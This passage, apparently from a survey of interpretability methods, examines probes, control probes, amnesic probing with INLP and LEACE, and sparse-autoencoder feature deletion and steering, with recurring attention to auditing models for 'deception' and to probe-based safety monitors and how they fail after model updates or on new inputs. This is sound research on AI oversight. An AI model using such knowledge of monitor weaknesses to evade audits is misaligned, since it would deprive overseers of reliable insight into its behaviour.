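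These objections affect how to interpret the number more than whether to use a control. The best control removes the shortcut that an auditor suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, by an average AUC of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

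A single dictionary feature is too simple to memorise the data, but choosing the best of 131,000 features on a small sample can turn up a match by chance, which a fresh test set would reveal. Another baseline is a dictionary with some parts frozen at random values. Korznikov and colleagues found that when a probe could combine five features, these partly frozen dictionaries came within 3–8% of fully trained ones.

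### Properties encoded without being needed

A selective probe shows that the property is in the activations, but not that the model needs it. To test whether the model does, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built tasks in which a property could not help. Their networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. From a standard collection of sentence pairs, they kept only those in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not distinguish one answer from another. They trained one set of networks on these pairs and another on an equally large sample of the full collection, then probed both for tense using separate sentences.

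For one typical design, the probe identified tense about equally well in networks trained with and without variation in tense. The scores were 82.8% and 82.9%, where guessing would give 50%. If networks encoded only what their task required, the probe should have done much worse on those trained without the variation. Results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject, at 78.8% and 79.5%, and for the number of the object. The filter that selected past-tense sentences agreed with the standard labels about 89% of the time, so a little variation in tense remained, but that seems too little to explain scores this close.

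Much of the information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the networks with random vectors instead, the same design's score for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, networks whose task did not require tense encoded it about as well as those whose task did.

In a final experiment, they used strings of letters instead of natural language. One string counted as following from another if both began with the same letter, a or b. They inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect c well above chance. Smaller networks did the task equally well but encoded c less well, which suggests that spare capacity allows irrelevant information to persist.

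A fine-tuned language model starts with every layer that pretraining produced. Pretraining text is full of lies, frauds and examinations, which the model had to follow to predict the next word. Suppose that developers fine-tune such a model to write software, and an auditor then decodes "deception" from it with high accuracy. The same probe might have worked before fine-tuning, because the new training need not have removed the information, even if none of the new behaviour depends on it. Probing the original model as well would show whether the signal is new, but the fine-tuned model might not use a new signal either.

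*Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports a similar pattern in fine-tuned speech models. Speech sounds remained decodable from the top layers of a model tuned to recognise speakers. But when the researchers did the reverse, reconstructing those layers' activations from known properties, speech sounds accounted for a negligible share of the activations. A decodable property may therefore make up very little of an activation, although even a small component could affect the output.

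### Where the probe and the model differ

The networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* were not transformers, but recent experiments find the same gap in transformers. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that one probe scored 100% at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, while interventions pointed to a hub at layer 5. Because the probe's score was the same at every layer, it did not help locate the hub.

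Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B while the model was instructed to answer factual questions wrongly. They ranked 16,384 SAE features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's weights, and again by how much a small change in the feature would shift the model between "True" and "False". The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one. Deleting 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 changed it on 27%. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed the answer on 6%, and deleting random features changed it on 1%.

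The contrast is weaker than it first appears. The shared features were selected partly because the model was sensitive to them, so a larger effect is unsurprising. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features changed 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Matching directions also ignores how strongly a feature fires. Features selected with firing strength taken into account changed 17.6% of answers. The probe therefore contained a good deal of information about what the model used, but its weights alone were a poor guide to which features mattered.

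Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to complete sequences of nested brackets. A probe could estimate the nesting depth (a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions), yet deleting the directions it had found caused no loss of accuracy. The model depended on the attention link from each closing bracket to the opening bracket it had to match. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1 point. However, further tests suggested that the attention step uses depth and distance to determine where to attend. The deletion showed that accuracy did not depend on those directions at that point in the network, but the model may still have used the information elsewhere.

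### Information, use and error

Philosophers of cognitive science distinguish carrying information from using it, and Harding applies this distinction to language models in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. Harding proposes that activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if a particular activation can misrepresent the property. The third criterion matters for explaining mistakes. For example, the claim that a model wrongly judged "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical because it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb makes sense only if an activation can misrepresent a word's part of speech. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps close equivalents of the first two criteria but drops the third as unnecessary for identifying a representation.

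A successful probe meets only the criterion of information. If Z is the property, h the activation and L the probe's expected cross-entropy on new examples, then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z without the activation h, H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known, and the mutual information I(Z; h) is the reduction. For a yes-or-no property that is equally likely to take either value, H(Z) is one bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property. The calculation does not involve the layers after h.

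To show that a model uses a property, Harding requires an intervention that reduces the information about that property in an activation, leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, and makes the model perform worse. Nobody knows how the later layers decode the property, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers and requires the intervention to reduce the information available to every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in. Other properties must stay intact because, if removing a noun's number also damages information about the sentence's grammatical structure, either loss could explain a worse answer. Researchers have tried to meet these requirements by erasing the property from the activations.

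### When a detector is enough

A monitor can use a feature to warn of a behaviour even if the feature does not cause it. Ritchie and colleagues point to devices that decode brain signals to move a cursor or an artificial limb. The engineers who build these devices pay little attention to whether the brain decodes the signals in the same way, because the device only has to work. Probes on language models can be similarly useful. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes complement classifiers that lack access to the model's internals in detecting attempted cyber-misuse.

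An auditor who wants to detect a property also has to ask whether a dictionary feature is the best detector available. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods on 113 yes-or-no datasets. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes, while the ordinary methods worked directly on the activations. To avoid favouring SAEs by picking winners afterwards, the researchers chose the method that did best on validation data for each dataset, as a practitioner would. They did this once with SAE probes among the options and once without, then compared the AUC of the two choices on test data.

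SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but including them as an option slightly lowered average performance. They did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce or one class was rare. In direct comparisons with logistic regression, they did no better when some labels were wrong and often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts, as in the French example.

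An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues favoured SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues show how a weak baseline could produce such a result. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, SAE probes beat the ordinary methods on 2.2% of datasets. On a sample of 60 datasets, the SAE win rate rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, but the ordinary probes still read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, and each side could choose between its last-token and whole-text versions, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

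Newer SAEs have not changed these results much. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) found only marginal gains over older SAEs on the same 113 datasets, though it found larger gains on another benchmark. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. The best SAE detected those features with an F1 score of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations averaged 0.974 on the most frequent features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues surveyed 138 SAE studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026). They note that some of the more favourable results also come from comparisons with last-token baselines, but they cannot attribute the whole disagreement to this because the studies used different models and data.

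Dictionaries still have some advantages over probes. They can suggest properties that nobody thought to label, and labelling errors don't affect their features. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar. On mislabelled sentences, it was more accurate than probes trained on the faulty labels, though researchers could also find the mislabelling with ordinary probes. When the target is known and the labels are reliable, an ordinary probe is usually the better monitor.

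Someone who defends a monitor on these grounds can leave causation aside, but has to show that the monitor works in deployment. Scores on familiar data are a poor guide to that. *Speculative Probing* (2026) reports that the probe with the best score on one set of unsafe prompts for Qwen3.5-9B scored 80.5 on that set but 69.0 on an outside set, where a rival scored 79.0. Tests on new kinds of input matter especially for a feature the model does not use, since the feature may no longer correlate with the behaviour on those inputs.

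The monitor also needs retesting whenever developers update the model, and AUC is the wrong measure for that test because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose that harmless prompts score between 0.1 and 0.4, harmful ones score between 0.6 and 0.9, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. If an update raises every score by 0.3, the order is still perfect, but every harmless prompt that scored above 0.2 now sets off the alarm. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that checks on ranking missed most of the updates that damaged a monitor. Measuring the false-alarm rate at the actual threshold, on a trusted set of harmless prompts, caught most of them. A general check for changes in the data also caught most of them, but it flagged about half of the updates that did no damage.

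## Evidence from erasing a property: amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to test whether a model does worse without a property. The experimenter uses a probe to find the property's directions in the activations, removes those directions, runs the rest of the model on what is left, and measures how the output changes.

According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), amnesic probing assumes that a probe can decode the property and that the experimenter can remove it cleanly. The first assumption is easy to check, and most later work on the method concerns the second.

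### How the erasure works

Elazar and colleagues used a procedure named iterative null-space projection (INLP), which runs as follows for a yes-or-no property:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activations at one layer. Its weights form a direction w.
2. Remove from every activation x its component along w:

   x′ = x − (w · x / ‖w‖²) w

3. Train a new probe on the altered activations, and remove its direction too.
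4. Stop when a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common value, the majority class.
5. Feed the final activations into the rest of the model and measure its behaviour.

After the second step w · x′ = 0, so the first probe gives the same answer for every input. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the probe's null space, which gives the method its name. A single round is rarely enough, because the first probe may use only some of the evidence for the property, and the next probe can use the rest. If the property has many possible values, the probe has a direction for each, and every round removes all these directions.

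Removing hundreds of directions would damage a model even if none of them was related to the property. Elazar and colleagues therefore repeat the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen directions. If removing these does as much harm as the erasure, there is no evidence that the model uses the property.

In their other control, they restore the property by attaching a short vector that encodes its correct value to each erased activation, then retraining the output layer to read that vector. If performance recovers, the missing property can account for the damage; otherwise, the erasure also removed something else. The retraining makes this control lenient, since attaching the labels to intact activations raised accuracy three or four points above the original.

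### Three results from BERT

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT. In the main experiment BERT received whole sentences and had to output each word, including the one it was looking at, so it was right about 94% of the time. They erased each property after the last layer, where the only remaining step converts the activation into scores for words. Three of the six properties gave very different results:

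| | End of a phrase | Coarse part of speech | Grammatical dependency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 22 | 264 | 738 |
| Majority class (%) | 58.51 | 31.76 | 11.44 |
| Probe accuracy before erasure (%) | 83.09 | 92.34 | 76.00 |
| Word prediction before erasure (%) | 94.00 | 94.12 | 94.12 |
| After erasing the property (%) | 94.32 | 61.92 | 7.05 |
| After removing random directions (%) | 93.86 | 89.65 | 12.31 |
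| After giving the property back (%) | 96.93 | 97.26 | 73.78 |

A probe can tell fairly well whether a word ends a phrase, but erasing this information slightly raised accuracy, so the output step evidently does not use it. Earlier layers may still use it. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict and erased the property from one layer at a time, the erasure did the most harm at layer 6.

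Coarse part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on) gives the clearest positive result. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than 5. When the experiment was run with hidden words, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. Where BERT had correctly predicted "and", "of" and "a", it now produced "rotate", "say" and "final". These mistakes also fit the loss of part of speech, since general damage alone would be less likely to make BERT confuse grammatical words with nouns and verbs.

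The dependency result looks the most dramatic, but it is the weakest evidence. This property is the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, and it has 41 values. To erase it, INLP removed 738 directions, which overlapped somewhat, from a space with 768 dimensions. The random control also left BERT almost unable to predict words. Elazar and colleagues count dependency among the properties that BERT needs, but a five-point gap between two badly damaged models is poor support for that, especially as giving the property back restored accuracy only to 74%.

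Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

### When a probe finds the wrong direction

The random control protects against removing too much, but not against removing the wrong thing. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that INLP is prone to removing the wrong thing when the property is correlated with something the model needs for its task.

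Suppose that an activation has two coordinates. The first holds what the model needs for its task, and the second holds a concept that the model ignores. The model answers "yes" whenever the first coordinate is positive. A perfect probe for the concept would have w = (0, 1), but because the concept and the task are correlated in the training data, the probe comes out tilted, with w = (0.6, 0.8). Now take two inputs that differ only in the concept, (1, 2) and (1, −2). The tilted probe still classifies both correctly, and the model answers "yes" to both. Projecting out w gives

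(1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24)

(1, −2) + 1.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2)

The model now answers "no" to the first input and "yes" to the second. The erasure made its answers depend on the concept, which it had not used before. An auditor would see the accuracy fall and wrongly conclude that the model had been using the concept.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can tilt without improving its accuracy, even if the concept's own coordinates already separate the two classes perfectly. Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the dividing line to the nearest examples. If the task coordinates also separate those few examples, tilting the line widens the margin, so training will tilt it.

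They then tested INLP on language classifiers that they had built not to use a given concept, by training them only on examples in which the concept took a single value. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradict each other, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Erasing negation should not have affected this classifier, but after enough rounds its accuracy fell to that of a random guess, unless the data used for the erasure had no correlation between negation and contradiction. On two collections of tweets, where the concepts were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%.

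An audit for deception would face the same difficulty. If most of the deceptive examples used to train the probe are negotiations and most of the honest ones are not, the "deception" directions will partly encode negotiation. A model that negotiates badly after the erasure may therefore never have represented deception. Giving the property back as a label offers some protection against this mistake, because a label for deception shouldn't restore the ability to negotiate. But the retraining that accompanies this step may repair part of the damage by other means.

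### Erasing with fewer directions

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduces an eraser that changes the activations much less. It relies on a theorem that a constant guess does as well as any linear classifier if and only if the mean activation is the same for every value of the property. The proof that equal means are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average score over a class is its score for the class's mean activation, and under the usual convex losses, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at their average. So if all the classes have the same mean, giving every input the score for that mean does at least as well as the original classifier.

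To erase a yes-or-no property, it is therefore enough to remove the difference between two means. Let δ be that difference, μ the overall mean, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations. When Σ has an inverse, the LEACE formula comes down to

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

A simpler method called mean projection uses the same direction but leaves out the covariances:

x′ = x − [δᵀx / δᵀδ] δ

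Both make the two means equal in one step. LEACE does this with the smallest possible average change to the activations. INLP takes many rounds because a probe's direction w usually differs from δ. The means therefore still differ after the projection, and the next probe can use the remaining difference.

When Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left a little of the property behind, while LEACE removed 17. The two methods also gave different results for where the property matters, with INLP doing the most harm at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had also found layer 11 for visible words, after subtracting the effect of random removal, so the layer 6 result probably reflects INLP's side effects.

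Because LEACE does little incidental damage, Belrose and colleagues could erase part of speech from every layer of larger models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder eraser raised it to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated the model's dependence on part of speech. Some of the LEACE figures may also be too high. Pythia 12B ended at 3.20 bits, although predicting from word frequencies alone achieves 2.66. Losing part of speech shouldn't make a model worse than that, so some of the increase probably comes from later layers receiving activations unlike those in training.

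*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats the full original experiment, including its controls, for the three properties with available data. The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure, with the matching random control in brackets. Accuracy without any erasure was 94.12%.

| Eraser | Dependency | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
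|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74 (4.67) | 14.60 (4.86) | 72.95 (90.21) |
| Mean projection | 79.49 (93.98) | 65.39 (93.85) | 86.87 (94.05) |
| LEACE | 86.82 (93.71) | 70.96 (94.01) | 90.18 (93.95) |

INLP failed the random control for two of the three properties, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the property. One of the two, fine part of speech, had passed in the original study, where accuracy was 12.31% after erasure and 56.47% for the control. INLP depends on random starting values, and this time it needed 765 directions instead of 585.

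The other two methods removed only 45 directions for fine part of speech, 41 for dependency and 12 for coarse part of speech. With so few directions removed, the random control barely affected BERT, and erasing the property did more harm than the control every time. Restoring the property then brought accuracy to nearly 97% in every case, compared with only 87% after INLP had erased dependency.

The rerun therefore supports the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but changes the estimates of how much. Erasing coarse part of speech lowers accuracy by 4 to 7 points rather than the original 32. Erasing dependency, which had appeared to matter most, lowers accuracy far less than erasing fine part of speech. These results come from single runs on one old model, and LEACE and mean projection may instead underestimate the effects, because they leave behind any information that a linear classifier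 can't read.

### Checking that the property is gone

A fair test of an eraser needs probes that were not used in the erasure. For *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) trained such validation probes on separate data. They tested BERT on sentences like "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where it had to prefer "locks" to "lock". The intervention targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and was meant to leave the number of the nearer noun ("keys") unchanged.

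For a yes-or-no property, if a validation probe gives probability p to one of the two values after the erasure, then

completeness = 1 − 2 |p − ½|

Completeness (C) equals 1 when the probe assigns equal probability to every value of the erased property and 0 when it assigns all the probability to one value. Selectivity (S) measures, on a similar scale, how little the erasure changes the predictions of the probe for the other property. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low.

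At BERT's last layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33, a selectivity of 0.78 and a reliability of 0.46. This completeness means that the validation probe's average confidence about whether the subject was singular or plural was still about 83%. RLACE, another linear eraser, did slightly worse. But AlterRep, which uses INLP's classifiers to push each activation to the opposite value instead of removing the value, had a completeness of 1.00 and a reliability of 0.83.

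Canby and colleagues suggest that the problem is erasure itself, not any one method. The subject of an English sentence is either singular or plural, so no input would produce an activation with number erased. This makes the score of 0.33 hard to interpret, because the validation probe was not trained on such activations and its confidence may be an accident rather than a sign that the information survived. It also weakens amnesic probing, because a model's response to an impossible activation may not show how it handles possible ones. Replacing one natural value with another, such as singular with plural, avoids the problem. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) continues in that direction, using the same three measures on Llama 3 8B, and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

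Auditors can also misread the probe scores they use to confirm an erasure. Successful erasure brings a probe's accuracy to chance, not below it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) fine-tuned small language models so that a probe could no longer tell memorised passages from paraphrases. Afterwards, a fresh probe got almost every answer wrong. An auditor who looked only for low accuracy would have declared the information gone, but anyone could recover it by reversing the probe's answers.

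AUC can mislead in a different way. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can still give an informative ranking when its mean is the same for both classes. For example, a score could always be 0 for honest texts, and for deceptive texts be 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both means are 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove along this score, yet the AUC is 0.75.

Later layers may also rebuild an erased property. After Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. These layers can recover the property from traces that a linear eraser misses, and possibly from the surrounding words. If erasing a property at one layer leaves the output unchanged, the model may have restored it before using it.

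### One property in several places

A failed erasure is easier to interpret if the model is known to need the property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) make this a condition of what they call usage-based probing. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* has BERT complete sentences such as "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", where choosing "goes" rather than "go" requires information about the subject's number. BERT does this well, so it must use number somewhere. The remaining question is which encodings of number are functional, meaning that BERT relies on them, and which are spurious, meaning that a probe can read them but BERT doesn't use them.

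They erased number with INLP, either at the subject noun or at the position of the missing verb, and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy BERT lost:

| Layer of the erasure | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the noun | 32 | 29 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| At the missing verb | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 33 |

Removing random directions at these layers lowered performance by at most one point. A probe could read the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but from layer 9 onwards BERT no longer needed it there, because the information had already moved to the verb's position. Most of it moved indirectly. Preventing the verb from attending to the noun lowered performance by about 10 points, while preventing every word from attending to the noun lowered it by up to 40.

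BERT also encoded number differently in nouns and verbs. When Lasri and colleagues erased directions learned from verbs at the noun's position, or directions learned from nouns at the verb's position, the erasure had no effect. Anyone who had tried only one of these mismatched erasures would have concluded that BERT doesn't use grammatical number. Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) report in *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* that the subject's number appears to be encoded in every word of the sentence, but that BERT uses it only at the subject and at the words that agree with it.

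Auditors seldom have a task that clearly requires the property they erase, as verb agreement requires grammatical number. A model can write insecure code without representing it as insecure, and auditors often want to know whether the model has done so. If erasing "insecure" has no effect, the experiment can't show whether the model doesn't need the concept or the auditor erased an encoding that the model doesn't use.

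### An idle feature and an idle concept

Auditors who work with a sparse dictionary usually delete a feature instead of erasing a property, and it is easy to treat the two as equivalent. The theorem behind LEACE shows why they aren't. Adding a term r, for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, turns the decoder's formula into an exact expression for the activation:

x = f₁D₁ + f₂D₂ + … + d + r

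Let Δᵢ be the difference in feature i's mean firing strength between inputs with and without the concept, and Δr the corresponding difference in r. The difference between the two mean activations is then

δ = Δ₁D₁ + Δ₂D₂ + … + Δr

Erasing the concept means removing all of δ. Deleting feature 1 removes only the term Δ₁D₁. Unless the other terms add up to zero, a linear classifier can still detect the concept, and a later layer could too. For example, after the "cryptographic keys" feature in GPT-2 small was deleted, several features that matched the concept nearly as well remained.

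The other terms are often substantial, partly because of feature absorption, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) was the first to study. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a test for absorption, which finds words whose first letter a linear probe identifies correctly but the main feature for that letter misses. Deleting the main feature changes nothing on words where it is inactive, even if the model uses the letter. The remainder r can also contain the property. The normalised reconstruction error was 0.21 in the dictionary that Tiwari and colleagues used for their truth probe, and any information about truth in that part of the activation would survive the deletion of every feature in the dictionary.

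Deleting a set of features comes closer to erasure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) grades dictionaries by how much deleting the features chosen for one concept harms a classifier for that concept while sparing the classifiers for others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) ran one of these tests on GPT-2 dictionaries, deleting up to 50 features at a time. These tests measure what classifiers can read, but an audit needs to measure the effect of the deletion on the model's behaviour.

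*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) does measure behaviour. On one task, deleting nine selected features together cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting random sets of nine left it at 93.6% on average. The random features matched the selected ones in how often and how strongly they fired. This is a stricter control than drawing features without matching, which would mostly pick inactive ones. The model clearly depends on the nine as a group, but the paper cautions that it may not need each of them. An auditor who deleted them one at a time could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model used none of them.

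Deleting more features doesn't always change more answers. As Tiwari and colleagues deleted more of the features that their probe shared with the model, the number of changed answers rose until they had removed about 96 features, and then declined. The later features pushed the answer the other way, so deleting them partly cancelled the effect of deleting the earlier ones. A set of features can therefore have a small total effect even when features within it have large, opposing effects.

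Rupa and Andy trained a probe to recognise passages that Pythia-70M had memorised, then projected the probe's direction out of the residual stream at one layer. The probe's advantage over a control fell from 0.64 to 0.16 at that layer, but the model still recited the passages, with a loss of at most 0.116 nats of log-probability per token. The model must hold the text somewhere to recite it, but it hardly uses the direction that seemed to represent this information.

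The same caution applies to a feature labelled "deception". If deleting it doesn't change the model's behaviour, an auditor has evidence that the behaviour doesn't depend on that feature alone, at that layer and on those inputs. To show that the model doesn't use information about deception, the auditor would have to erase the whole difference δ at every layer and token position where the model might read it. Even then, the model could still use an encoding that a linear eraser can't remove.

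## Evidence from deleting or steering a single feature

An auditor can directly test whether a feature matters by deleting it and comparing the model's outputs with and without it, though deleting one feature doesn't remove a concept from the model. In steering, the auditor strengthens the feature instead. Both methods give causal evidence, which labels and probes can't, but either can mislead an auditor about whether the model uses the feature.

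### How to delete a feature

Let g(h) be the logits that the model produces when an experimenter puts the activation h at the dictionary's layer and runs the remaining layers as usual. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* defines the effect of deleting feature i on a given prompt as

Δᵢ = g(x̂ − fᵢDᵢ) − g(x̂)

The term fᵢDᵢ is the feature's contribution to the reconstruction x̂. Both runs use the reconstruction, so they differ only in that contribution. Comparing the edited run with the untouched model, g(x), would be a mistake because the edited run also lacks the remainder r that the dictionary failed to capture. If losing r lowered the logit of the right answer by 0.5, features that the model ignores would appear to have an effect of −0.5.

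The alternative is to subtract the feature from the original activation and use the untouched model as the baseline:

Δᵢ = g(x − fᵢDᵢ) − g(x)

Moghadasi and Ghaderi deleted the "cryptographic keys" feature in this way. This method keeps the model closer to its normal operation, because an imperfect reconstruction can itself impair the model. But it also leaves r in place, and if r contains some of the same information as the feature, it may hide the effect of deleting the feature.

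The experimenter also has to choose a value to replace fᵢ. Zero ablation uses 0, as in both formulas, and mean ablation uses the feature's average over a body of text. The choice hardly matters for a feature that fires at strength 3 on one token in a hundred, because its mean is 0.03. It matters more for a feature that is nearly always on. If the feature's values run from 9 to 11, its mean falls within that usual range, but later layers never receive a zero in normal use.

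Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared ways of ablating attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between tokens. The model's final normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream, so the division amplifies whatever remains. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where the head contributed most, this amplification occurred 100% of the time with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation, and 90.66% when they substituted the head's output on unrelated text. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head's own contribution to that logit had been positive. Rushing and Nanda therefore suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

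Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all of these choices on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the fact they assert, and let v₁ and v₂ be a unit's values on them. Replacing v₁ with some other value v is then a dose of

λ = (2v − v₁ − v₂) / (v₁ − v₂)

At λ = 1 the unit's value is unchanged, at λ = 0 the unit no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at λ = −1 it has the value from the other prompt. If v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 1, zero ablation corresponds to λ = −2, which overshoots the other prompt's value. If v₂ = 0, it corresponds to λ = −1. Zero ablation is therefore sensible for a feature that is inactive on neutral prompts, but too strong if the feature is only less active on them.

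### Features that steer well

To steer with feature i, Arad and colleagues replace its firing strength fᵢ with fᵢ + s · f_max, where f_max is the strength of the most active feature at that point and s is the steering factor. They use two scores to predict whether this will work. The input score is the fraction of a feature's top activating tokens that also appear among its top 20 logit-lens tokens. For the output score, they steer with s = 10 on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the logit-lens token that the model now ranks highest. They then compute

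P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the value of P with steering minus its value without steering. The "primary" feature from Gemma 2, which made the model repeat "school", has an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature, which made the model write fluent sentences about hair, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808.

A few of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled score high on both, but even these tend to have odd effects when used for steering. Amplifying a feature whose top logit-lens token is "contact" makes the model write "lenses" repeatedly, as if "contact" had just appeared in the text and the model were completing the phrase.

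Choosing features by output score makes steering more effective. An output-score threshold of 0.01 removes about 60% of features. With a threshold of 0.9, the average number of logit-lens tokens per generated text rises from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random makes no significant difference.

Arad and colleagues also tested the filter on AxBench, a public benchmark on which SAE steering had done badly. A judge model rates each text from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B were:

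| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE steering, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE steering, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE steering, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, a weakly supervised method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, which is true relative to AxBench's published scores. Relative to the unfiltered rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues suggest the rerun scored higher than the original because it sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. With filtering, SAE steering still matches or nearly matches ReFT-r1, but asking the model for the concept works about twice as well.

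A high output score is evidence that a feature can control the output when amplified far beyond its usual strength. A low score is only weak evidence that the model does not use the feature. The score covers only the tokens on the feature's own logit-lens list, so it would miss a feature that affects the output by changing what later layers attend to. Features in the middle of the network, which score low on both measures, may well affect the output in this way.

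### Clear labels and useful features

If interpretable features were generally the ones that affect behaviour, SAEs with clearer features should steer better. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity, and gave each a label score and an AxBench steering score. The two rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the SAE with the better label score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

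The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among the sparsest dictionaries, in which about 50 features fired per token. When about 520 fired, it was −0.22, which is compatible with no relationship given only 15 dictionaries. The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly show whether a clearly labelled feature steers better than an obscure one in the same dictionary.

Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328, while selecting by output score raised it to 0.233. They report a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage gain from their selection, and conclude that the link between interpretability and steering disappears among the most effective features. But a dictionary that steered poorly at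 first can gain more, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected features steer.

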